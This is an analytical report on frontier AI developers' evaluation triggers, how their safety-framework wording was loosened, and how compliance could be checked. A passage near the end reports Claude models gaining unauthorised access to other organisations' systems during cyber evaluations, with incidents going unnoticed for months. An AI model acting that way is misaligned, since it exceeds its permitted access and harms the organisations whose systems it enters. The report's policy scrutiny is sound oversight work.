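| Trigger | Fires before the danger exists? | Can an outsider verify it? | How a developer could game it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step assessment (Anthropic) | Yes, if preliminary checks are frequent | Only dates, if published | Delay the preliminary check | Low until the second step |
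| Score on a public benchmark (Magic) | Yes, if the score is low enough, but only once | Yes, for a released model | Hold down the score | Very low |
| Comparison with outside models (G42) | Yes, for a developer well behind the frontier | Partly, from public scores | Choose convenient benchmarks | Very low |
| Leading indicators (Microsoft) | Probably | Only dates, if published | Interpret an undefined cut-off generously | Low, but recurring |
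| Reference class (Meta) | Yes, if the expectations are sound | Hardly | Choose a class that makes high scores look normal | Low |
| Major update (Amazon) | Not if the danger arises in internal use | Partly, since releases are public | Split the update or call it minor | Rises with the number of updates |
| Stage gate (OpenAI) | Yes, if it comes before the run | Only if the company reports it | Define "frontier" or "stage" narrowly | High if a run has to wait |

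The triggers that outsiders can see most easily tend to come too late. Anyone can see a product launch, but a test at that point can't prevent earlier theft or internal use. The start of a training run comes early enough, but usually nobody outside the company knows about it. A benchmark score has a similar trade-off, because outsiders can check it by repeating the test, but only once the model is available.

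A rule is easiest to game when it contains an undefined adjective such as "major", "material" or "frontier". A number is harder to dispute, though a company could train a model to do poorly on a particular benchmark, or delay running it. Automated tests on fixed dates are the easiest to protect from gaming, because anyone with the records can see a missed date. Gates are harder to protect, because a company under competitive pressure will be tempted to lower a standard that is holding up its largest run. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused great cost and delays to frontier research.

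A leading developer could reasonably combine several of these rules by running automated tests at least every eight weeks, setting a written cut-off for the comprehensive assessment, and adding gates before its largest training runs and before first internal use. A company well behind the frontier could start with a comparison like G42's and a low benchmark threshold like Magic's, if it decides in advance which tests it will run once its models catch up.

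## Wording the clause: what developers promised and how it changed

After choosing a quantity, an interval and a test, a developer still has to write the clause that sets when the test is due. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Naver each published such a clause with a growth figure, and all four removed the figure between February 2025 and July 2026.

| Developer and version | Date | Trigger | Main verb | What replaced it |
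|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | September 2023 | Fourfold growth in effective compute; every three months | "will conduct" | Version 2.0 |
| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 | Fourfold growth; six months of accumulated improvements | "will routinely test" | Risk Reports every three to six months (version 3.0, February 2026) |
| OpenAI Beta | December 2023 | Twofold growth in effective compute | "will" | A "plausible chance" test (version 2, April 2025) |
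| Google DeepMind 1.0 | May 2024 | Sixfold growth; three months of fine-tuning progress | "aiming to" | Regular evaluation, with no figure (version 2.0, February 2025) |
| Naver, first version | June 2024 | Every quarter; sixfold growth in performance | "our goal is"; "will" for the sixfold case | Assessment before launch and evaluation after it (version 2.0, July 2026) |

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks to study how these policies change. As of September 2026, Anthropic's framework was at version 3.4, OpenAI's at version 2, Google DeepMind's at version 3.1 and Naver's at version 2.0. OpenAI had also added its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, alongside the Preparedness Framework.

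### How Anthropic loosened its interval

In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it "will conduct" an evaluation after every fourfold jump in effective compute and every three months, so anyone with the dates and the compute figures could have checked whether it did. In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold figure, lengthened the calendar interval to six months, and softened the wording around both. It now said that it would "routinely" test its models, and that it "should ideally" finish the full assessment and decide what to do within about a month of a model reaching the trigger. Anthropic could therefore take three months over an assessment without breaking a promise.

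Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because the three-month schedule had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods. It had also just finished a round of tests three days late because its staff were improving their elicitation.

The longer interval brought the two conditions roughly into line. In a footnote to the 2024 policy, Anthropic put the growth in training compute for frontier models at 4.2 times a year and the effect of better algorithms at 2.8 times, which multiply to about 11.8. At that rate, fourfold growth takes

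12 × ln(4) / ln(11.8) ≈ 6.7 months

The fourfold and six-month conditions would then fall due at nearly the same time, about twice a year. Under the 2023 policy, the three-month condition alone required four rounds of evaluation a year.

The 2024 revision also removed the sixfold safety buffer, which Anthropic had only ever "aimed" for. Anthropic was candid that the science of evaluations was too immature to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. Instead, it asked its testers to match the efforts of likely attackers and to forecast informally how much results might improve before the next round. But the fourfold interval was meant to keep growth between tests inside the buffer. Without the buffer, the policy no longer included a reason to think that fourfold growth was safe.

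Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped both the fourfold and six-month conditions. Anthropic described the new reporting schedule in its announcement but did not mention removing the compute trigger.

### What Risk Reports require

A Risk Report is a public document in which Anthropic assesses the catastrophic risks of its models. Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic "will publish" one every three to six months, covering its models as they stood on a date no more than 30 days before publication. For each model covered, Anthropic must describe how the model could cause a catastrophe, the results of capability and alignment evaluations, and the safeguards in place. It must also say whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

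The reports cover all publicly deployed models. They cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that it could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automating research, than models in an earlier report. Anthropic must treat any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research as meeting that test.

Anthropic must publish a separate analysis between reports when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of that determination.

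Risk Reports are an improvement for outsiders, who can see if six months pass without one. In 2023 Anthropic promised only to share evaluation results "where possible" after deployment, so it could have missed a test without anyone outside the company noticing. In each report, Anthropic must also disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the last one and revisit its decisions to use covered models internally between reports.

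The schedule is weaker as an evaluation trigger. It fixes the date of publication, but the tests behind a report could be several months old. It also doesn't require a test during a training run, which was the main purpose of the fourfold clause. The 30-day limit for internal models starts only when Anthropic determines that a model's risks are significantly greater, and the policy sets no deadline for that determination. If Anthropic took six weeks to decide after staff began using a new model, it could publish the analysis ten weeks after the model came into use and still meet every deadline.

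How much a model can grow between reports depends on the pace of progress. The policy's example of normal progress is a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each increase threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, effective compute grows threefold in six months, less than the old fourfold limit. The policy defines a dangerous acceleration as twice the normal rate of progress, which in this example means 81-fold growth in a year. Effective compute would then grow ninefold between two reports six months apart. A schedule that looks adequate at the normal pace would therefore allow more growth between reports during the kind of acceleration that Anthropic says it is watching for.

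Anthropic still uses growth in effective compute to explain one of its capability thresholds, but no longer to schedule tests. It did something similar in its 2024 policy, where the corresponding threshold was roughly 1,000-fold growth in a single year.

External review could make up for part of what the schedule lacks. Anthropic must have at least one outside reviewer examine a report if it covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their comments. They assess the quality of the reasoning, the information supplied and the redactions. Their assignment doesn't include judging whether Anthropic ran its tests early enough, though they could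 raise this as a disagreement.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Naver

OpenAI replaced its doubling rule with a judgement about risk. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not already address. In principle this is broader than the old rule, because it could apply to a model fine-tuned with hardly any extra compute. However, OpenAI has to estimate the chance before it tests the model, and the framework doesn't set a probability for "plausible". If OpenAI thought the chance was 2 per cent and a critic thought it was 10, both could claim to be applying the clause correctly.

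A footnote in the same version weakens its treatment of fine-tuned models. As Zhu reports, OpenAI wrote that models fine-tuned, distilled or quantised (compressed) from one below the High threshold would ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Post-training can improve a model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, so a model just below High might cross the threshold. OpenAI's change log for version 2 lists twelve changes but omits this one.

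Google DeepMind never made as firm a promise as Anthropic or OpenAI. In its first framework, it was "aiming" to evaluate its models after sixfold growth in effective compute and after three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 2.0 stated an intention about as strong, to evaluate its most powerful models regularly, but dropped both thresholds. If Google had let effective compute grow twentyfold without a test, it would have missed the aim in version 1.0 by a wide margin, whereas a reader of version 2.0 could have objected only that the testing did not seem regular.

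Google made similar changes elsewhere. Zhu found that version 2.0 described one capability threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Version 3.0, in September 2025, kept the acceleration but removed the example and the years, and Google's announcement described the definitions as "sharpened". A promise that red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard) "will" lead to updates of the company's safety cases became a statement that it "may" update them if necessary. But of the 16 existing commitments that changed materially in version 3.1, ten became stronger.

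Naver's 2024 clause set a goal of evaluating systems every quarter, but said Naver "will" assess them before the quarter was over if performance had increased sixfold. The early assessment was therefore a firmer commitment than the quarterly one. In July 2026 Naver replaced the clause with an impact assessment before launch and evaluations afterwards. It said in a press release that it was replacing a single criterion based on performance with separate criteria for context, use case and impact. Like any test tied to a launch, the new assessment comes too late for dangers that arise during training or internal use.

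### The ladder from "will" to "may"

Zhu ranks the verbs in these policies on four levels. "Must", "will" and "commit to" are at the top, followed by "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage". The top level matches what this report has called a commitment, and the second matches a stated aim.

A trigger might require a developer to evaluate each frontier model before its effective compute exceeds four times that of the last model evaluated. The table shows what a reader could say if a model reached five times the earlier model's effective compute without a test.

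| Wording | What a reader could hold the developer to |
|---|---|
| "We will evaluate…" | The test itself. The developer has broken its commitment |
| "We evaluate…" | Probably the same, though the developer could reply that it was describing its usual practice |
| "We aim to evaluate…" | An honest attempt. The developer has to show that it planned the test, or explain why it missed it |
| "We may evaluate…" | Nothing. The clause permits a test and permits leaving it out |
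| "We recommend that developers evaluate…" | Nothing about its own models, although ignoring its own advice would be embarrassing |

Zhu counts the plain present tense as a full commitment because policies commonly state standing rules that way. This is sensible, but a careful drafter would write "will" to avoid any dispute.

A developer can also weaken a clause without changing its verb, by adding "where appropriate" or an undefined word such as "major", which leaves open what the clause covers. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive would decide how to interpret text that was unintentionally ambiguous. Someone in the company has to make these decisions, but this rule lets Anthropic interpret its own promise.

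Parts of the same clause can also differ in how binding they are. Anthropic's 2024 clause combined a firm duty to test with a soft deadline for finishing. An enforceable trigger needs "will" for the test, the deadline and the response to a bad result, because testing on time achieves very little if the company then ignores the result.

Anthropic has weakened its promised response in stages. In 2023 it committed to pause scaling whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. The 2024 policy promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if the required safeguards were not ready, and allowed faster or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. It still promised to pause training any model at least as capable as one that already needed stronger security, until that security was in place. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has promised to delay development for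 lack of a strong safety argument only in certain situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Its more demanding safety standards are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

### The case for flexible wording

Developers reasonably argue that fixed wording goes out of date. Anthropic said in 2024 that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or turn out to be too cautious. It also said that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. After reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and a better process for tracking compliance. These aims partly conflict, because compliance is easier to track when the requirement is fixed.

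By February 2026, Anthropic was also arguing that its models, which it had expected to cross the capability thresholds fairly clearly, had instead entered a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, the models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.

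This is a good argument against repeating quick biology tests at every fourfold increase, since developers learn little more from those tests once a model passes them. It is a much weaker argument against having any interval at all, because if the informative studies take many months, a developer needs an early trigger for starting them. The argument also applies less well to domains where models can still improve on the tests.

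Anthropic's other main argument is that if one developer pauses to add safeguards while the rest continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused may lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic added that some of the security measures it would eventually need might be impossible without help from governments. The competition argument applies less strongly to testing than to pausing, because a company can test its models on schedule whatever its rivals do. The tests cost money and may delay the company by some weeks, but it can carry on afterwards if the results are good. Neither argument explains why Anthropic dropped the fourfold trigger in particular.

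Shortly before version 3.0, Anthropic had made a promise that was both flexible and fairly specific. Ruling out that a model had reached the threshold for automated AI research had become difficult and more subjective than Anthropic liked. So when it released Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. The clause requires no compute figure, and its baseline stays fixed because it is a named model. "Clearly" leaves some room for argument, but outsiders can at least compare benchmark scores once a model is released.

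Critics of flexible wording mostly object that it prevents anyone else from judging the developer. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online discussion of the 2024 policy, the critic who objected to the word "routinely" wanted a plain commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. SaferAI accepted that this might be pragmatic while the science is uncertain, but concluded that the frameworks were better suited to helping companies improve their own methods than to holding them to account.

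Much of the disagreement disappears if the flexibility is in a limited exception and the verb stays strong. For example, a developer could write:

*We will complete a full evaluation before a model's effective compute exceeds four times that of the last model we fully evaluated, and in any case within six months of that evaluation. The Responsible Scaling Officer may extend the six-month limit once, by up to 30 days. We will publish the date of each evaluation, and the reason for any extension, within a week.*

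This clause doesn't name any tests, so staff can change tests as methods improve. A team that needed three more days to improve its elicitation could take them without breaking the policy, and readers would know. The clause settles the baseline problem by measuring growth from the last fully evaluated model. It still relies on the developer to measure effective compute honestly, which no wording can guarantee.

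### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 54 per cent, so the low scores partly reflect companies' failure to adopt practices that others already had.

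SaferAI scored Naver 90 per cent, G42 50 and Meta 0 on how often developers evaluate their models. The criterion seems to reward clauses that set both a calendar interval and an amount of growth. Naver's clause had both, while G42 had a six-monthly screen. The criterion gives less weight to how firm the commitment is, since Naver scored high even though its quarterly evaluation was only a goal. SaferAI assessed whether a framework contained a commitment, without judging how good it was or whether the company kept it. A high score therefore means that a developer wrote a specific clause, and Naver's score does not establish that it tested its models more often than Meta.

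The marks date from 2025. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Naver have all revised their frameworks since then. Naver has removed the clause that earned it a mark of 90 per cent, so anyone who quoted that mark in late 2026 would be crediting Naver with a promise it had dropped. Zhu recommends that researchers state which version of a framework they scored and rescore it after each revision.

### How much developers disclose when they revise

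Zhu mainly asked whether readers would learn about such changes from the developer's own account of a revision. He compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. He counted a change as material, rather than simple rewording, if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, what it discloses, or what follows from it.

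Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened or removed a commitment or moved it out of the framework's binding text. This does not mean that the frameworks became weaker overall. The figure leaves out 173 new commitments, and including them brings the share down to about 48 per cent. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another. Excluding these mixed cases lowers the 75 per cent to 70. The figures also treat all commitments as equally important, so losing a pause clause counts the same as losing a detail about monitoring.

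For eight of the twelve pairs, the developer had published an account of what changed, such as a change log or an announcement. (The other four were all xAI's.) Zhu sorted the 392 material changes in these pairs into three groups:

| Group | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced: the account identifies the change and its direction | 36% | Meta said that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
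| Partly announced: the account mentions the subject but not what happened to it | 34% | Microsoft said it was adjusting how often it reviews its framework, but not that the interval had grown from six months to twelve |
| Silent: the account does not mention it | 30% | OpenAI's promise to keep enabling external research and government access became a discretionary clause on outside evaluation |

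On Zhu's strict reading, which treats partly announced changes as silent, 64 per cent of changes were silent, compared with 30 per cent on the lenient reading. A partial announcement is more useful than none to a reader with limited time. Someone who sees that Microsoft is "adjusting" an interval at least knows where to look, but OpenAI's change log gives readers no reason to check the clause on government access.

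A longer account did not necessarily cover a larger share of the changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, and 67 per cent of the changes were silent on the strict reading. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 was 358 words long, and 48 per cent were silent. Google DeepMind listed six separate changes, while Anthropic mostly explained its reasoning. Across the eight pairs, accounts with more separate items tended to leave fewer changes silent, but eight cases are too few to establish this firmly.

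Some changes come without a new version number. In March 2025, Meta replaced the file of its version 1.1 with a different text under the same label. The original applied to models that would match or exceed the abilities of existing frontier models, and the replacement dropped the words "match or". The two texts therefore differ on whether a model that only equalled the frontier was covered.

### Changes to triggers, and the missing fourfold figure

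In Zhu's study, 69 of the material changes concerned triggers and thresholds, and 60 of these were in revisions with an account. On the strict reading, 60 per cent of those 60 changes were silent, close to the overall rate. On the lenient reading, 18 per cent were, the lowest rate among the nine categories. Developers therefore usually mentioned that something about their triggers or thresholds had changed, but often didn't say what. The category combines rules about when to test with rules about which results matter, so the figures don't show how often developers disclosed a change to a test's timing alone.

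Anthropic's fourfold trigger shows how much the coding depends on judgement. Zhu first recorded the trigger as removed and the change as silent. After checking again, he decided that the schedule for Risk Reports was the trigger's successor, so he recoded the trigger as weakened. He also recoded the change as partly announced, because Anthropic had announced the new schedule. Both versions are defensible. The schedule keeps the requirement to re-examine the models every few months, but readers could not tell from the announcement whether a large training run would still require a test halfway through.

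The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only human coder. A Claude model did the first pass with him, and Claude models also did the repeat runs, the blind check and the second coding. Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disputed cases himself. Agreement between coders shows that they apply his rules consistently, not that the rules are right. Claude was also coding the policies of its own developer, Anthropic, along with those of Anthropic's competitors. Zhu has published the full dataset with the original passages, so anyone can check his decisions.

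After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell from 67 to 64 per cent and the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent. The strict rate is therefore fairly stable, but the lenient rate depends heavily on what counts as mentioning a change. Two other Claude models also classified changes as announced, partly announced or silent, and their agreement with Zhu was below the level usually required for even tentative conclusions.

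The same problem affects Zhu's finding that developers disclose weakenings less often than strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures are 33 and 30 per cent. Developers seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often but to be vaguer about weakenings. Zhu says that a silent change is not evidence of an intention to hide it. The people who write a change log may just describe the new features they worked on.

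He proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. A redline, which marks every difference between two texts, does most of this automatically. Anthropic publishes redlines for its smaller revisions but did not publish one for version 3.0. Zhu checked the redline for version 3.1 and found that it marked all five material changes, two of which Anthropic's written summaries had not fully identified. But a redline doesn't explain which edits matter, and a reader could easily overlook a deleted trigger in an almost entirely rewritten policy. One more sentence in the version 3.0 announcement would have been enough: "We have removed the requirement to assess a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute."

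## Checking whether a developer kept to its trigger

Even a firmly worded clause is of little use to the public if nobody can tell whether the developer kept it. To check a clause like Anthropic's fourfold rule, a reader needs to know:

- which model the developer last tested fully, and when
- the effective compute of that model
- the effective compute of the new model
- how much time has passed since the last full test, or how much post-training work the developer has done, depending on the clause
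- when the developer tested the new model, and how thoroughly

With these facts, the check is simple arithmetic. In practice, developers publish few of them.

### Two models released under numerical triggers

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, when its fourfold and six-month conditions were both in force. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, less than two months before it dropped its doubling rule.

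| Fact | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Last fully tested model, and date | Inferable: presumably Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025 | Inferable only in part: OpenAI had several recent models, including o1 |
| Effective compute of that model | Missing | Missing |
| Effective compute of the new model | Missing: Anthropic gives its conclusion, not a figure | Missing: outsiders can estimate raw compute to within a factor of about five |
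| Time or post-training work since | Inferable: about two and a half months since the release of Opus 4 | Inferable from release dates, but the doubling rule set no time limit |
| Date and depth of the new test | Published: Anthropic concluded that no full round was due | Missing for the dates of any tests at each doubling |

Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* restates both conditions. According to a passage quoted in a newsletter by Bhakthan, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.1 met neither, so the company did not have to run a new round of evaluations.

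An outsider can confirm that six months had not passed between the Opus 4 assessment and the release of Opus 4.1. Otherwise, Anthropic would have had to finish assessing Opus 4 by early February, more than three months before releasing it. Under the three-month interval in the 2023 policy, the release dates alone would not have shown whether a new assessment was due. If the Opus 4 assessment had ended in April, for example, a new one would have been due before Opus 4.1 came out.

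Readers have to trust Anthropic on compute, though the public benchmark scale described earlier offers a rough check. Fourfold growth in effective compute corresponds to a rise of about 0.23 on that scale, or between 0.17 and 0.28 depending on the slope. A smaller rise would support Anthropic's conclusion, and a larger one would cast doubt on it unless Anthropic built both versions on the same pretrained model. In that case, effective compute did not grow at all under its definition, however much fine-tuning raised the scores.

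OpenAI's rule is harder to check because it required tests during training. Epoch AI's highest estimate of the compute for GPT-4.5 is 4.6 times its lowest, a range of more than two doublings. Suppose the central estimate was ten times the compute of the last tested model. The true figure could then be from about 5 to 21 times, and a checker wouldn't know whether the rule required two tests or four. Test results for the finished model wouldn't show whether OpenAI had followed the rule, since it could have produced them without testing at any of the earlier doublings.

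Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a log of its test dates and the effective compute at each. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI tested at each doubling of effective compute, or whether Google DeepMind met its aim of testing at each sixfold increase. The lack of a log is not evidence that either company missed a test.

Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, collects complaints that outsiders cannot verify safety frameworks. He cites British government advice that observers with the same information should be able to agree on whether a model has met a threshold. A fourfold or twofold rule comes fairly close to that standard if the developer specifies how it measures growth, but outsiders mostly lack the information they need to apply the rule.

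Developers could supply much of the information needed for this check before training begins. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) suggests that they disclose a run's expected dates and compute, the abilities they expect the model to have, and which evaluators will test it and for how many weeks. After release, anyone could compare the plan with what happened. Belfield expects this to take little extra work, since companies already have the information. However, competitors could use it to infer costs and release dates, so he would let companies share the most sensitive details only with bodies such as their home governments. The disclosed figure would also be raw compute, so a checker would still have to estimate efficiency gains.

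### Four failures that look alike

When a developer releases a model without a convincing test result, a reader can't tell what went wrong. The developer may have tested too late, tested superficially, used the wrong checkpoint, or run a good test and not published the result.

| Failure | Example | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Late test | A model reaches fourfold growth on 1 March and the developer tests it on 1 May | Dated records of compute and tests |
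| Shallow test | The developer tests on time, but without tools or repeated attempts | Elicitation methods, run-time budgets and attempts per task |
| Wrong checkpoint | The developer tests a copy at 3.5 times the baseline's effective compute and releases a model at 5 times | The identity and compute of the tested copy and of the released model |
| Unpublished test | The developer runs a full test on time and doesn't report it | The test record itself, seen by an outside reviewer |

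Some of these failures are more serious than others. An unpublished test may have protected the public as well as a published one if the company acted on the result. A shallow test can be worse than a late one because it gives people a reason to stop worrying. In the checkpoint example, effective compute grew about 1.4-fold after the test, which would use up nearly all of the 1.5-fold margin in Anthropic's original buffer. The tested copy may also have lacked the final fine-tuning.

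A developer that wants to keep its results private could publish a cryptographic hash of each test record on the day it completes the test. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file changes the code. An auditor who later saw the record could confirm that it existed on that date and that nobody had altered it since, though this would not show that the test was sound.

### Anthropic's account of its first year

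The best-documented lapses are those that Anthropic reported itself. In October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and listed four shortfalls, including the round of tests that finished three days late. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the rate used earlier, it rises by about 2 per cent in three days, so the delay hardly mattered.

The weak elicitation was potentially much more serious. Some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, and best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts. Davidson and colleagues estimated that chain-of-thought prompting improved performance on many benchmarks by as much as a more than ninefold increase in training compute would. A gain close to that size on a dangerous task would have exceeded the sixfold buffer.

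Anthropic believed that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. A staff member's defence was that elicitation had been weak but the models were still far below the thresholds. That defence is reasonable while scores are very low, but it was much weaker by 2026, when Anthropic's models were passing most of its quick biology tests.

In one domain, Anthropic had not explicitly designed its evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer and relied instead on observation and rough predictions. A test in that domain could be run on time and still not provide the protection assumed when the fourfold interval was set. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

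In the remaining shortfall, Anthropic had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy evaluation without updating the policy, which could be read as requiring an update. In an online discussion, a critic made the related accusation that Anthropic had treated a firm threshold on those tasks as only a warning line. Another participant checked the 2023 text and found that it listed the five tasks only as examples, and the critic apologised. Unclear wording can therefore lead a checker to report a breach that didn't happen.

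Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It had little to gain by inventing lapses, so its account is credible evidence that the four occurred. But the company chose what to examine and how to describe it, and readers can't tell whether an outside reviewer would have found more.

### The record under the 2026 reporting schedule

The reporting schedule that replaced the fourfold rule is easier to check. Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the new policy in February 2026. The second appeared on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The policy took effect on 24 February, so the second report met the six-month limit. The 30-day gap between the end of the period covered and publication was the longest the policy allows.

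The rules for individual models have been more troublesome. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* examines how Anthropic handled Claude Mythos Preview, which it began using internally on 24 February. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and published its risk analysis the same day. Version 3.0 of the policy already required such an analysis by public deployment, or within 30 days after a determination about an internal model.

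Several partner companies had been using Mythos for weeks by 7 April. If giving them access counted as public deployment, the analysis was late. The post's author thinks it probably was late, because Anthropic treated the model as publicly deployed once it had extended access to more than 40 further organisations, and the author could find no principled difference between the two groups. The policy didn't define "public deployment", so Anthropic could still disagree.

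Whether Anthropic met the 30-day deadline is even less clear. The analysis was on time if Anthropic made its determination on or after 8 March, 12 days after staff began using the model, or if it never made one. Anthropic described the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models", without saying whether the increase was significant. The author asked Claude Opus 4.6, which responded that there was a strong case that the rule had applied, but the author was less sure. The author thinks most of this matters little for catastrophic risk, except that a company should be able to follow its own checklist.

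The tests may have been on time even if the analysis was late. Outsiders can see a lapse in publication more easily than a lapse in testing.

Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report for each model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it kept that promise. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, and readers could easily confirm this.

The August Risk Report disclosed a failure in safeguards rather than in the timing of tests. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had processed 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off. The lapse must have begun by September 2025, well before the first Risk Report, which shows that regular reports do not guarantee prompt disclosure.

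thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had been sceptical of these reports but came to value them, because Anthropic revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose. He added that his favourable view depends on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst of it. Self-reporting always has this weakness, and it also makes comparisons unfair, since a company that admits its mistakes can look worse than one that says nothing.

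### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

The record on triggers is thin, but researchers have studied how companies treated other promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. These covered subjects such as red-teaming, security and public reporting.

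Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 indicators and gave each company a 1 or a 0 on each, using only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations and agreed on 363. The whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored 83, Anthropic 80 and Google 77, while Apple, which signed a year later than most, scored 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, for which the paper gives an average of 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 in another. The lower figure fits the individual results. Eleven companies scored zero and three scored 66.7 per cent, the highest any company achieved. For the average to be 22.9, the other two would have had to average 83.

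A zero on an indicator means the researchers did not find enough public evidence, so a company may have scored zero on a promise it kept but published nothing about. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Scores can also be too high. Companies with no audio or image models received full marks for watermarking because the promise did not apply to them.

The scores are weak evidence of whether companies kept to their evaluation triggers. The White House commitments included no testing interval, and the researchers asked whether a company had done red-teaming, not when or how often. A company that tested its main model once, six months late, would get the same mark as one that tested at every doubling. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for red-teaming across all the specified risks, but that does not show that either kept to its schedule.

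Few assessments directly examine whether developers comply with their safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this is because most frameworks are new, little information is public and there are no standardised external audits.

### What staff and internal reviews can find

Employees can see much of what outsiders can't, including when a test began and which checkpoint it used. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously, and at least one person who can receive the reports is an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. An earlier version of the system ran on an outside company's platform, according to an Anthropic employee. The employee said staff could use it from a personal device or after leaving Anthropic, and could exchange messages with the investigator.

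Anthropic must investigate each report and update its board every quarter, whether or not the complaints are justified. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board and "may" tell the public, but doesn't have to. The system could therefore work well inside the company without outsiders learning anything from it.

A reporting channel also depends on somebody noticing the problem. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search, which relied on AI agents, missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic discovered them in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

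In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar points out that Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. By then, one incident from April had gone undetected for about three months and the January incident for about seven. None of these incidents was a missed test, but they show that a developer may not know what happened in its own evaluations until someone outside gives it a reason to look.

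Anthropic also promises regular internal reviews and, roughly once a year, a third-party review of whether it followed its main procedural commitments. Anthropic has dropped its fourfold and six-month rules, under which a reviewer with access to internal records could easily have identified a late test, so a reviewer would now mostly check reporting dates and approvals. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the findings. The reviewer also doesn't have to judge the quality of the tests, because the review covers procedure and not "substantive outcomes".

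Many developers promise less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of twelve companies a score of zero for internal audit, and the median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. The scores cover only what the frameworks contain, and some companies may do more in private.

### What outside evaluators can find

In the online discussion of Anthropic's 2024 policy, an Anthropic employee said he knew of no outside organisation able to audit the company's compliance. METR staff partly disagreed. They acknowledged METR's limited capacity but thought companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle. They also suggested work that would take less effort than a full evaluation, such as going through a checklist of good practice or embedding a METR employee to observe the company's processes.

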